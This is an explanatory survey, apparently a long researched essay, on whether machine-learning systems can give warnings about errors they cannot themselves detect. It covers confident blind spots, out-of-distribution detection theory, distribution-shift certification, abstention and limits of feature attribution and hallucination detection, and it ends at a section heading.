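# Can an AI System Signal Failures It Cannot Itself Detect?

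## What it means to signal a fault without detecting it

A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from examples, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that someone wrote. Classifiers that read X-rays, detectors that find cars in video and language models that answer questions all learn this way, and all make mistakes. Most also produce a number that people read as confidence. For a classifier, this is usually the probability it assigns to its top label, called the maximum softmax probability. If confidence drops when the system is wrong, people can manage the errors by checking low-confidence answers, but this check misses errors made with high confidence. Researchers in machine learning, medicine and philosophy have asked whether a system that makes such an error can still produce some other signal that would reveal it to a person or another program.

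*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes known unknowns, which a model gets wrong with low confidence, from unknown unknowns, which it gets wrong with high confidence. Its example is a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs using pictures in which every dog is black and every cat is white or brown. Colour separates these pictures perfectly, so the classifier may rely on it alone and ignore noses and whiskers. If it does, it will label a white dog "cat" with high confidence. The usual safeguard, described in Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning*, has a person verify a photo only when the model is uncertain about it, so it misses that dog.

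The cut-off for "high" confidence is arbitrary, as *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) points out, but researchers typically set it at 0.65 for two-class problems. A classifier whose confidence matches its accuracy is still wrong in about a third of the cases it answers at 0.65, so one error just above the cut-off is unsurprising. White dogs are different because the classifier systematically misclassifies them. They form a blind spot, a kind of input on which a system errs while its confidence stays high.

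### Detection, signalling and the hospital tag

A system detects a fault when something it computes distinguishes its wrong outputs from its right ones. It signals a fault when an outsider, using knowledge the system lacks, can infer the fault from what the system emits. A cue is anything that supports such an inference.

An invented example illustrates the difference between signaling a fault and detecting it. A hospital trains a model to find pneumonia on chest X-rays. Films from its intensive-care ward have one metal tag in the corner, and films from its outpatient clinic have a different one. Pneumonia is common in the ward and rare in the clinic, so the model learns to predict pneumonia from the tags. A second hospital then uses the model, but its technicians use the same two tags to mark which of two machines took the film, so the tags have no connection with illness. The model is right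 on 800 of 1,000 films there and wrong on 200, and its confidence is 0.97 every time.

That confidence does not detect the model's failures. The standard measure of detection is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a score ranks a random failure above a random success. Perfect ranking gives 1.0 and guessing gives 0.5. A score that never varies also gets exactly 0.5, because it produces only ties, which count half. But suppose the model also comes with a heat map, which shows the parts of the film that most influenced the answer, and on every film the bright patch is on the tag. A radiologist who sees this knows that tags don't cause disease, which the training data never showed, so she can conclude that the model is unfit for use.

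She cannot tell which 200 answers are wrong, because the patch also sits on the tag in the 800 right answers. The heat map therefore scores 0.5 at picking out errors, too. It gives a model-level warning, which is a reason to withdraw the model or reread all 1,000 films. A case-level warning distinguishes one film from another, and only this kind lets the hospital keep the model running and recheck part of its work. A study that shows a system gives one kind of warning does not show that it gives the other.

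The tag is more plausible than it may seem. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared on 34.2% of the films from Mount Sinai Hospital and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. When the films from these two sites were pooled, predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. A network trained on the pool reached 0.931 on new films from the same two sites and 0.815 on films from Indiana. When the team resampled the training pool so that both sites had the same rate of pneumonia, the gap nearly disappeared, with an AUROC of 0.739 at the two training sites and 0.732 in Indiana.

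Zech and colleagues also trained a separate network to identify the hospital. It was right for more than 99.9% of the films from the two main sites, and its heat maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. These maps show that a network could use the token to identify the hospital, but not whether the pneumonia model did so. Other parts of the picture also revealed the hospital. On films from the National Institutes of Health, about 36 of the 49 regions of the picture were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty. If a pneumonia model relied on such diffuse traces, its heat map could lie over the lungs and a radiologist would see nothing wrong, so heat maps could be less useful on real films than in the invented example.

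### Measuring a warning

Evaluating warnings about individual cases requires counts. Suppose the second hospital starts flagging any film whose score on some measure passes a threshold, and that the 1,000 invented films divide as follows.

| | Model wrong | Model right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag raised | 140 | 160 | 300 |
| No flag | 60 | 640 | 700 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The flag's sensitivity, the share of wrong answers it catches, is 70% (140 of 200). Its specificity, the share of right answers it leaves unflagged, is 80% (640 of 800). A lower threshold would catch more errors and raise more false alarms. The AUROC summarizes performance across all possible thresholds. For a yes-or-no flag, it equals the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.75 here.

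Anyone acting on the flag will care more about its positive predictive value, the share of raised flags that mark a real failure. Here it is 140 of 300, or 47%. This share depends on how common failures are. On a better model that errs on only 20 films in 1,000, the same flag would catch 14 errors and raise 196 false alarms, for a positive predictive value below 7%. The same is true of disease screening. Zech and colleagues set one model to catch 95% of pneumonia cases at both Mount Sinai, where pneumonia was common, and the National Institutes of Health, where it was rare. The model's specificity was similar at the two sites (25% and 21%), but 40% of its alarms were correct at Mount Sinai and only 1.5% at the National Institutes of Health.

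If the hospital sends every flagged film to a radiologist, the model answers the remaining 700. Its coverage, the share of cases it answers, is then 70%. Its selective risk, the error rate on those cases, is 60 in 700, or 8.6%, down from 20%. The radiologist rereads 160 films that the model had read correctly, and 60 wrong answers still go out unflagged.

Calibration is a separate property. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 97% of the answers it gives at 0.97 are correct. The X-ray model is overconfident because only 80% of its answers at 0.97 are correct. An engineer could fix this by replacing every 0.97 with 0.80. The model would then be perfectly calibrated on these films, but its confidence would still have an AUROC of 0.5. The corrected number would accurately warn users of the model's overall error rate without helping them find which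 answers are wrong.

### Four cues

Apart from confidence, four cues recur in the research. An out-of-distribution (OOD) flag marks an individual input as unlike the training data when a score crosses a threshold. The system may or may not make an error on such an input. Input attribution, most commonly a heat map, shows which parts of an input most influenced the output. To interpret it, a viewer must know which parts should matter.

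A system abstains when it declines to answer or passes the case to a person. An outsider can recognize this signal without special skill, but the system needs some internal basis for choosing when to abstain. A feature-level monitor reads a model's activations, the numbers that pass between the network's layers, while the model runs. It may use a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations to detect some property. It may instead use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a few active features from a large learned set.

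### Outsiders who go looking

People can also look for blind spots without waiting for a cue. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost paid crowd workers to submit web pages that a hate-speech or adult-content classifier would get wrong. The bonus, at most 50 cents a page, grew with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer. Inspecting random pages is inefficient because hate speech makes up less than 0.1% of web pages. If the classifier is right 95% of the time, someone has to read about 20,000 random pages to find one hateful page that it labeled harmless. The researchers compared the workers with a stronger baseline, a sample spread evenly over the range of confidence scores. The hate-speech classifier was wrong on 27% of the pages that workers submitted and 9% of the sampled pages. For the adult-content classifier, the figures were just over 25% and 16%. In a quarter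 of the errors that workers found, the classifier had labeled the page benign with 100% confidence.

Lakkaraju and colleagues automated part of the search for confident errors. Their method groups similar inputs that the model labelled confidently, asks a person for the true labels of a few, and requests more labels from groups where errors turn up. On cat and dog photographs, it often sampled white chihuahuas and brown dogs and seldom sampled white cats. It also did better than two baselines that picked the images farthest from the training data, even though the baselines had access to that data and the method did not. Distance from the training data was a poorer guide to confident errors than the true labels of a few similar images. However, the method is no better than blind search unless the errors cluster together and the recorded features separate the cluster from its surroundings.

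In other projects, outsiders provide more than labels. In *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models*, crowd workers receive a readable rule that approximates how the model reaches its confident predictions, and they try to find where it breaks. Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *What Should You Know?*, had workers list the objects that ought to identify a scene and, separately, name the objects that a heat map highlighted. In one example, the classifier labelled a kitchen a conference room. The heat map highlighted a chair and the ceiling, while the workers' list included a microwave, an oven, a counter and a sink. The researchers then treated other confident answers in the same cluster of images as suspect, which improved detection of unknown unknowns by 31% over earlier methods. So although a heat map in the hospital example can discredit only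 the model as a whole, heat maps can narrow suspicion to a group of cases, provided that the model's bad habit shows up on some kinds of image and not on others.

Outside knowledge can also reveal individual errors. In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) encoded such knowledge in short programs, none longer than 60 lines. Cars do not vanish for one frame of video and then return, so one program raises a warning whenever a car does this in a detector's output. The detector processes each frame separately and lacks this knowledge, but its flickering boxes signal the fault to anyone who has it. The team checked 50 random warnings from each program and found that 88% to 100% pointed to real model errors, depending on the program. Some of those errors were as high as the 94th percentile of the detector's confidence. The check measured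 positive predictive value, which does not account for errors that triggered no warning.

Some blind spots are undetectable from the inside because the system receives the same input whether or not its behaviour is appropriate. MIT News' *Identifying artificial intelligence “blind spots”* gives the example of a driverless car whose sensors cannot tell an ambulance with flashing lights from a large white car. Since both produce the same readings, nothing the car computes from them can distinguish the two. Researchers at MIT and Microsoft used human corrections to find such blind spots. A person who watches the system and steps in when it errs will approve of its behaviour near many white cars but object to the same behaviour near an ambulance. These contradictory verdicts mark the situation as a possible blind spot, even if the system acted acceptably nine times in ten. The researchers tested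 this method in video games with a simulated human. The resulting warning applies to everything the car perceives as a large white vehicle, because the car still cannot tell which ones are ambulances.

### Information that a system holds and does not report

The driverless car lacks the information it needs, but in other failures the system has the information and its answer does not reflect it. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) label a language model's false answer HK− if the model does not hold the right answer and HK+ if it does. Uncertainty does not reliably reveal HK+ errors. In tests on Llama and Gemma models, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that a significant proportion of these errors occurred with high certainty.

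A model can also hold the relevant facts without detecting its error. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked models from four companies to choose which of two similar scientists fitted a description containing one decisive fact. Error rates over 2,925 questions ran from 2.5% to 37%. Depending on the model, 36% to 80% of the errors were on questions where the model answered correctly when asked about each scientist's decisive fact separately. The researchers then tried to catch such errors in a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. Detectors that used its activations or its uncertainty reached AUROCs of only 0.53 to 0.66, while a checker that had both scientists' full profiles reached 0.987. The comparison is uneven by design, as Hu and colleagues note, but it is instructive because the checker had outside knowledge that the other detectors lacked.

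*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) provides a cleaner case of an unreported verdict. The study asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered YES every time. Its errors were therefore exactly the invalid conclusions, so any score that separates valid from invalid conclusions also separates the model's correct answers from its errors. A probe on the activations did this with an AUROC of 0.96. The margin between the model's own output scores for YES and NO, which requires no probe, did nearly as well, at 0.89. Every margin was on the YES side of the threshold, so the differences among them never affected the answer. Moving the threshold to a single value fitted on other problems raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

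This model detects its errors in the sense defined above, because it computes a number that separates them, but that number is not used in its answer. Villuri and colleagues distinguish this mis-set threshold from cases where a probe can find the verdict in the activations but the output scores lack it, and from cases where the verdict can't be found at all. Only the mis-set threshold can be fixed by changing one number. When they had the same model track positions along longer paths on a grid, the margin scored 0.54 and the probe 0.58, so there was almost nothing to recover.

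Larger claims of hidden knowledge need more care. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 patient cases, of which 144 described a hazard. The model's answers flagged 65 of the hazards, or 45%, while a probe on its activations separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. The researchers subtract one figure from the other and report a gap of 53 percentage points between internal knowledge and output. But 45% is a sensitivity at one threshold and 0.982 measures ranking over all thresholds, so the difference has no clear meaning. The hazards also came mostly from one source. A single physician wrote 200 of the cases, including 132 hazards, while the other 200 were real patient messages with only 12 hazards. A rule that used only the source of each case would reach an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe did much better than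 that, but some of its success may still rest on differences in writing style between the two sources.

Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, distinguishes between the information a system contains, the information it uses to settle on or abandon a conclusion, and the information available to its self-assessment. This distinction answers the philosopher Maria Lasonen-Aarnio's question of how reasoners could be sensitive to errors they have failed to detect. A system could be sensitive to such an error if the process that keeps or drops its conclusions used a signal that was unavailable to its self-assessment. Agolli grants that no study has yet shown a current system built quite this way.

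The arithmetic in Agolli's worked example applies to any warning that can overrule the system. In the example, a self-assessment judges 920 of 1,000 conclusions correctly. The system, guided by its internal signal, keeps 101 conclusions that the self-assessment rejects, and the self-assessment is wrong about 57 of them. A veto acts only where the two disagree, so giving the self-assessment a veto would discard 57 sound conclusions to remove 44 unsound ones, even though it is right 92% of the time overall.

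## What can be proved about warnings from inside a model

A monitor that reads a model's internal features can use only the information that those features preserve. If two inputs produce identical features, every such monitor gives them the same score. The driverless car cannot tell an ambulance from a white car because its sensors do not record the difference. A network can also lose information after the sensors record it, because its layers discard details that did not help with the training task. For example, the camera may record the flashing lights, but a later layer may discard them.

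If the model also computes its answer from those features, it gives both inputs the same answer. When the correct answers differ, the model is wrong on at least one input, and nothing computed from the features can show which. The limit is weaker when only some errors share features with correct answers. Suppose half of a model's errors produce features that no correct answer produces, while the other half share a single set of feature values with all the correct answers. The best possible score ranks the first half above every correct answer and ties the second half with the correct answers, so no score can have an AUROC above 0.75.

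This argument assumes only that the monitor reads nothing else. A monitor that also reads the raw input, an earlier layer or a second sensor may avoid this limit. Exact collisions should be rare in networks whose features are long lists of decimals, but near-collisions are almost as harmful to a monitor whose score changes smoothly. Experiments are needed to measure how much the features overlap in real networks.

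### Learning what counts as unfamiliar

An OOD flag is also hard to learn because the training data contain only familiar inputs, a problem that remains even when the features preserve everything. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) worked out when such learning is possible. In their setup, some new inputs come from the training distribution and the rest from another source, in unknown proportions. A learning algorithm picks one rule from a fixed class, and the rule either assigns an input to a known category or marks it as OOD. OOD detection is learnable if the algorithm's error rate approaches that of the best rule in the class as training data grow, at a guaranteed speed that holds for every pair of sources under consideration.

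Fang and colleagues derive a condition that any learnable case must meet. Let α be the share of unfamiliar inputs, and let R_in(h) and R_out(h) be the error rates of a rule h on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. For every α, the following must hold:

min [(1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h)] = (1 − α) min R_in(h) + α min R_out(h)

Each minimum is taken over all rules in the class. The left side uses a single rule for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, while the right side can use a different rule for each. The condition therefore holds only if one rule can do as well on each kind of input as the best rule for that kind.

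This condition fails when the sources overlap. Suppose half of the familiar inputs and half of the unfamiliar ones fall in the same region and look alike there. The right side is zero, because a rule that flags nothing can be perfect on familiar inputs and a rule that flags everything is perfect on unfamiliar ones. But a single rule has to either flag inputs in the shared region or let them through, so with equal numbers of each kind, it errs on at least a quarter of all inputs.

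Detection can remain unlearnable even if the sources never overlap. Fang and colleagues prove this for classes of rules with a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs the class can label in every possible way. A finite VC dimension normally guarantees that a classifier can learn from examples. The theorem also requires that at least one rule flags each input and that there is no limit on how many inputs a rule can accept. Ordinary neural networks meet these conditions. Ranking inputs instead of giving each a yes-or-no flag does not help, because a parallel theorem covers AUROC.

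There is an exception when the set of possible inputs is finite, as it is for digital images of a fixed size, but it helps little in practice. With a single known category, the class must contain nearly every way of dividing those images into familiar and unfamiliar, and the training data would in effect have to cover most of the images that can occur.

The impossibility result depends on requiring one detector to handle every unfamiliar source, which real deployments may not need. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect a universal OOD detector, but that detection is learnable when unfamiliar images differ clearly from the training images in content and style.

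Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, obtain more positive results by relaxing the definition of learnability. Fang and colleagues use uniform learnability, which requires a single amount of training data to suffice for every pair of sources. Non-uniform learnability lets the amount depend on the sources, so a more complicated training distribution can require more data.

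A detector may be unable to learn to recognize unfamiliar inputs even when they never overlap with training inputs. Suppose training inputs are spread between 0 and 1, and all unfamiliar inputs sit at one point that the training source never produces. A detector cannot identify that point from any finite training sample. Garov and Chaudhuri use a class of this kind, with a VC dimension of 1, to disprove a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a finite VC dimension would suffice whenever some rule separates the sources perfectly. They also show that no method can keep its error rate below α(1 − α) for every pair of separate sources, where α is the share of inputs that are unfamiliar. If that share is 10%, the bound is 9%, and a detector that never flags anything has an error rate of 10%.

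The positive results require some distance between the sources of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If unfamiliar inputs always lie farther than a known distance τ from familiar ones, a detector can accept everything within τ of a training example and flag the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms decline as training examples fill the familiar region. If that region also has a known maximum width, one sample size works for all cases, but it can be enormous. Covering a region ten times as wide as τ takes on the order of 10ⁿ examples when each input has n independent dimensions. Garov and Chaudhuri obtain similar results without a fixed gap if the sources don't overlap and the density of at least one changes smoothly, which limits how often inputs from the two sources lie close together.

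Nobody can verify such a distance before the unfamiliar inputs arrive, and in some failures it does not exist. In the invented hospital example, the second hospital's films look like the training films, so even a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) flag could miss the model's errors.

### Certifying a model on new data

Research on testable learning with distribution shift bounds the error rate directly, instead of asking whether inputs are unfamiliar. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024) give the learner labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled inputs from where the model will be used. The learner either rejects the batch or accepts it and supplies a classifier. It must meet two requirements, each with high probability. Soundness requires that if the learner accepts, the classifier's error rate on the new distribution is at most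 a chosen ε. Completeness requires that the learner accept if the new inputs follow the training distribution.

A hypothetical example shows how unlabelled data can support such a guarantee. A blood test gives readings from 0 to 1, and patients are ill if their reading is at or above some unknown threshold. In the training data, the highest reading from a healthy patient is 0.48 and the lowest from an ill patient is 0.52. The true threshold must lie between them, and the learner picks 0.50. Its answers can be wrong only for readings in that gap, so its error rate is at most the share of new readings that fall there.

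Suppose the clinic will tolerate an error rate of 5%. If 12 of 1,000 new readings fall in the gap, at most 1.2% of the answers are wrong, so with some allowance for sampling error, the learner accepts. If 300 fall in the gap, it rejects, even though 0.50 may be exactly right. When new readings follow the training distribution, the gap contains on average about 2/n of them, where n is the number of training examples, so a learner with enough data will accept.

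This certificate behaves differently from an OOD flag. If the training readings rarely exceeded 0.6 and every new reading is above 0.9, an OOD flag would probably mark them all, even though the threshold classifies them correctly. A much smaller shift that concentrated readings around 0.50 would lead the learner to reject.

The guarantee depends on the true rule being a threshold. Suppose patients are ill only between 0.5 and 0.8, and the training readings run evenly from 0 to 0.75. A threshold still fits the training data perfectly. If every new reading is 0.9, none falls in the gap, so the learner accepts them and certifies an error rate near zero. But every answer is wrong, and the error can't be detected from the unlabelled readings.

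Klivans and colleagues measure this problem with λ, the smallest sum of training error and new-data error that any single rule in the class achieves. In the example, λ is one third. A threshold above 0.9 classifies every new reading correctly but misclassifies the third of training readings that lie above 0.5. The researchers prove that no learner can guarantee an error rate below some fixed multiple of λ. Computing λ requires labels for the new data, so a clinic without those labels cannot tell whether the guarantee is useful.

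Real inputs have many dimensions, which makes the gap harder to find. Klivans and colleagues give efficient methods for several simple classes, including decision trees and rules with a flat boundary, when the training data follow a standard distribution such as a Gaussian. One method compares averages of products of a few features in the training data and the new data, and rejects the new data if the averages differ. Some other classes have no efficient method. For convex regions in d dimensions, any learner that can reject data in this way needs time exponential in d, whereas ordinary learning needs time exponential in roughly the square root of d. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) gives an efficient method for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units. The networks used to read X-rays or write text have many layers, and nobody knows whether they can express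 the true rule.

Completeness is also a weak requirement, because a learner can satisfy it while rejecting every shift, even harmless ones. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift*, built learners that accept a broad range of benign shifts. Their test compares the trained classifier only with rules close to it, and checks whether they disagree more on the new data than on the training data. The test runs separately from training, so a hospital could in principle test a model that a company had trained. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives learners that tolerate shifts up to a chosen size. Theorists are still debating what a learner should guarantee when the true rule lies outside the class. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes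 one answer, based on requiring a predictor's errors to be uncorrelated with every rule in the class.

### Abstaining on individual cases

Rejecting a whole batch is a model-level warning. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) provides a case-level counterpart that works for arbitrary new inputs, including those chosen by an adversary. The learner again sees labelled training examples and unlabelled new inputs. It outputs a classifier and a set of inputs on which the classifier will answer. With high probability, the classifier declines only a small share of training-like inputs and wrongly answers only a small share of new inputs.

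Their algorithm, Rejectron, first trains a classifier. It then searches the class for a rival rule that agrees with the classifier on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the new inputs, counting only disagreements on inputs the classifier still answers. If the search finds a rival, the classifier stops answering wherever the two disagree, and the algorithm searches again. Each rival found removes more than a fraction ε of the new inputs, so the search ends within 1/ε rounds.

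Few errors can remain when the search ends. The true rule belongs to the class by assumption, and it agrees with the classifier on all the training examples. If the classifier were still wrong on more than a fraction ε of the new inputs, the true rule would be a rival, and the search would have continued.

In a simplified version of the hospital example, suppose the tags had predicted pneumonia perfectly in the training films. A rule based on the tags and a rule based on the lungs would fit those films equally well. At the second hospital, they would disagree on exactly the 200 films that the tag rule gets wrong. Rejectron could decline those films without new labels and without anyone knowing that the tags are medically irrelevant. This works only if the class contains an accurate rule based on the lungs and the search finds it. Other rules that fit the training films might also lead the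 algorithm to decline films that the model had classified correctly.

The formal guarantee is loose. For a class of VC dimension 10, with 100,000 training examples and as many new inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues' formula allows the algorithm to decline up to about 10% of training-like inputs and answer up to about 20% of new inputs wrongly. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better for every class. A neural network's VC dimension grows with its number of weights, often millions or billions, so the formula usually guarantees nothing for large networks.

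The error rate in the guarantee also differs from selective risk because it counts wrong answers as a share of all new inputs, including those the system declines. If a system answers only 10% of inputs, a guaranteed error rate of 5% would allow half of its answers to be wrong. There is no fixed limit on how many new inputs the system declines, because declining all of them may be the only safe course when they look nothing like the training data.

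The guarantee holds only if the true rule belongs to the known class and stays the same between training and use. If the best rule in the class errs at rate η on the data from both training and use, no algorithm can guarantee a combined rate of errors and refusals below the order of √η. An unavoidable error rate of 1% could become a combined rate on the order of 10%.

Unlabelled new inputs are essential when someone is trying to defeat the system. An adversary who finds an input that the system gets confidently wrong can submit it repeatedly, and a system with a fixed abstention rule will answer wrongly every time. A learner that examines the whole batch can notice the repetition. Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simple version of their method on handwritten letters. In one test they repeated misclassified letters many times, and in another they added capitals to a lower-case task. The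 letters the method declined to classify were mostly the repeated ones or the capitals. They advise against using the method when the training data underrepresent some group of people, because the refusals would then fall mainly on that group.

Batch rejection and case-by-case abstention are closely related. Klivans and colleagues show how to build a batch tester from a case-by-case learner, and *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives the reverse construction. If a batch tester rejects after examining m new inputs, it has distinguished the new data from the training data. The construction extracts from it a test that distinguishes single inputs and beats guessing by at least the order of 1/m, then builds case-by-case abstention from such tests. In this setting, a warning about the whole batch can therefore help find the suspect cases.

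### When attributions mislead

A radiologist who sees a heat map highlight a metal tag infers that the model's answer depends on the tag. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such inferences can be no better than guesses when the attribution method behind the heat map is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output on this input and its average output on some baseline, such as an all-black image. It is linear if, in a model that adds up a separate effect for each feature, every feature gets the attribution it would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most common methods, have both properties.

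The problem appears in models with a single input feature. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, completeness requires the attribution to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0. Each invented model below follows one straight line from 0 to 0.5 and another from 0.5 onwards.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Effect of a small increase from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
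| Steady rise | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| Plateau | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No change |
| Peak | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near the input and any attribution value, some model has both. Someone who sees only the attribution therefore cannot distinguish between models that behave differently near the input. If a test for spurious features uses only these attributions, its sensitivity and specificity in the worst case add up to no more than 100%, which is no better than a coin flip.

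The theorem assumes that the class of models can represent simple piecewise-linear functions and that the baseline includes inputs some distance from the one under study. Neural networks in ordinary use meet both assumptions. But the result concerns the worst case over all models in the class, and training might tend to produce models whose attributions are informative. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this by training ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing, both at identifying which features affected the output and at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output. The image tests treated each pixel as a separate feature, whereas people usually look for a bright patch, so these tests are weaker evidence about heat maps as radiologists use them.

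Simpler methods do better in one narrow case. The gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as a feature changes, correctly shows whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change. But removing a tag is a large change, and the gradient may not predict its effect. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly on altered inputs instead. The hospital could answer its question directly by digitally swapping the two tags and checking whether the diagnosis changes.

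Correlated inputs create another problem. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider a lender's model that uses income and the ratio of debt to income. Because the two are strongly correlated, retraining the model with a different random seed can reverse their order of importance. Caraker and colleagues call a ranking faithful if it matches the attributions of the model at hand, stable if it stays the same for every retrained model, and complete if it orders every pair of features. (This is a different sense of "complete" from the one that Bilodeau and colleagues use.)

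No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose income has the larger attribution in one trained model and the debt ratio has the larger attribution in another. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say income. A stable ranking keeps that order for both models, so it is unfaithful to the second.

The proof assumes only that retraining can reverse the order of features, and such reversals are common. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging attributions over 25 or more retrained models brought reversals below 1%, but interchangeable features are tied in the averaged ranking.

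However, a warning about one deployed model does not need stability. If two models rely on different features, their rankings should differ. The theorem matters more when a hospital retrains its model, because an attribution showing that the old version did not rely on tags does not establish the same for the new one.

### Detecting false statements in general

Language models often produce fluent but false statements, known as hallucinations. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, asked whether a detector could learn to recognize them from true statements alone. In their setup, there is a list of possible worlds, each defined by the set of statements true in it. The detector is given the list but not told which world is real. It receives true statements one at a time and can check whether the language model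 would produce any given statement. It succeeds if, after some finite time, it always answers correctly whether the language model ever produces a falsehood.

Karbasi and colleagues prove that this is possible exactly when a learner could eventually identify the real world from its true statements. In 1980, Dana Angluin characterized the collections of worlds that allow such identification, and few collections qualify.

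A simple collection of possible worlds shows why. In one world, every statement on a numbered list is true, and for each number n there is another world in which only the first n are true. The language model under test produces every statement on the list. The detector first receives statement 1 repeatedly. It must eventually report that the model hallucinates, since statement 1 may be the only true one. It then receives statement 2 repeatedly until it reports hallucination again, then statement 3, and so on. If this continues forever, every statement is true and the model never hallucinates, yet the detector keeps reporting that it does.

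The example Karbasi and colleagues give does not work. They state that no detector exists when the worlds are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, and so on. But the smallest number seen so far eventually identifies the right world, so by their own theorem a detector does exist. The mistake does not affect the theorem.

The result reverses if the detector is also shown labelled errors. A detector that sees every possible statement in turn, each correctly marked true or false, can succeed for any such list of worlds. It reports no hallucination until it meets a statement marked false that the model would produce. If the model produces any falsehood, that statement eventually appears with its label, and the detector's verdict is correct from then on.

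Neither set of assumptions matches practice. Real detectors are seldom trained only on true statements. The probe that Villuri and colleagues used to separate valid from invalid conclusions, for instance, learned from labelled examples of both. But no expert can label every false statement, and the theorem sets no limit on how long the detector may take. Its verdict also applies to the model as a whole, so it does not identify which answers are false. A single falsehood makes "hallucinates" the correct verdict, and today's language models are already known to hallucinate. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs and whether it still works when some labels are wrong.

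## Tests of unfamiliar-input flags on image classifiers

The learnability theorems rule out a universal OOD detector, but a detector may still work against particular sources of unfamiliar inputs. Most experiments on this use image classifiers. Researchers typically train a classifier on one collection of pictures, test it on a mix of pictures from that collection and another, and check whether some score separates the two.

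### How the scores work

An image classifier first turns a picture x into a list of numbers φ(x), its features, which usually has hundreds or thousands of entries. A last layer turns the features into one number per class, the logit z_c. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest probability that a classifier's softmax output gives to any class. Suppose a classifier for cats, dogs and trucks gives a picture logits of 4, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3, so the MSP is 54.6/58.3, or 0.94. Logits of 14, 11 and 10 would give the same MSP, because only the differences between logits matter. Softmax probabilities therefore compare the known classes with each other and, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, need not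 measure whether the input belongs to any of them.

The energy score keeps the overall size of the logits:

E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(z_k)

The energy is −4.07 for the first set of logits and −14.07 for the second. Familiar inputs often have lower energy than unfamiliar ones, so a detector flags inputs with high energy.

Other scores work directly on the features. The Mahalanobis score measures how far the features lie from the average of the nearest class, relative to how much familiar features normally vary:

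d(x) = min_c (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average of the features for class c in the training data, and the matrix S records how features vary around those averages. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 1. A departure of 10 adds 1 to the score if it is in the first feature and 100 if it is in the second. The nearest-neighbour score does without averages. It is the distance from φ(x) to the k-th closest training example:

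d_k(x) = ‖φ(x) − φ_(k)‖

An ensemble is a set of networks trained on the same data, usually from different random starting points. Its uncertainty splits into two parts, where the entropy H measures how evenly probability is spread over the classes:

H(average of the networks' p) = average of the networks' H(p) + disagreement

If two networks both give a picture a 50% chance of being a cat and a 50% chance of being a dog, the entropy of their averaged prediction is 1 bit, each network's own entropy is also 1 bit, and disagreement is zero. If one network is certain of "cat" and the other of "dog", the entropy of the averaged prediction is still 1 bit, but all of it is disagreement. If both are certain of "dog" and the picture shows a cat, all of these quantities are zero.

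Engineers usually set a flag's threshold on familiar validation data, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) describes, because they have no unfamiliar data yet. A common threshold lets 95% of familiar inputs through. Researchers then report what share of unfamiliar inputs also gets through.

### What the scores measure

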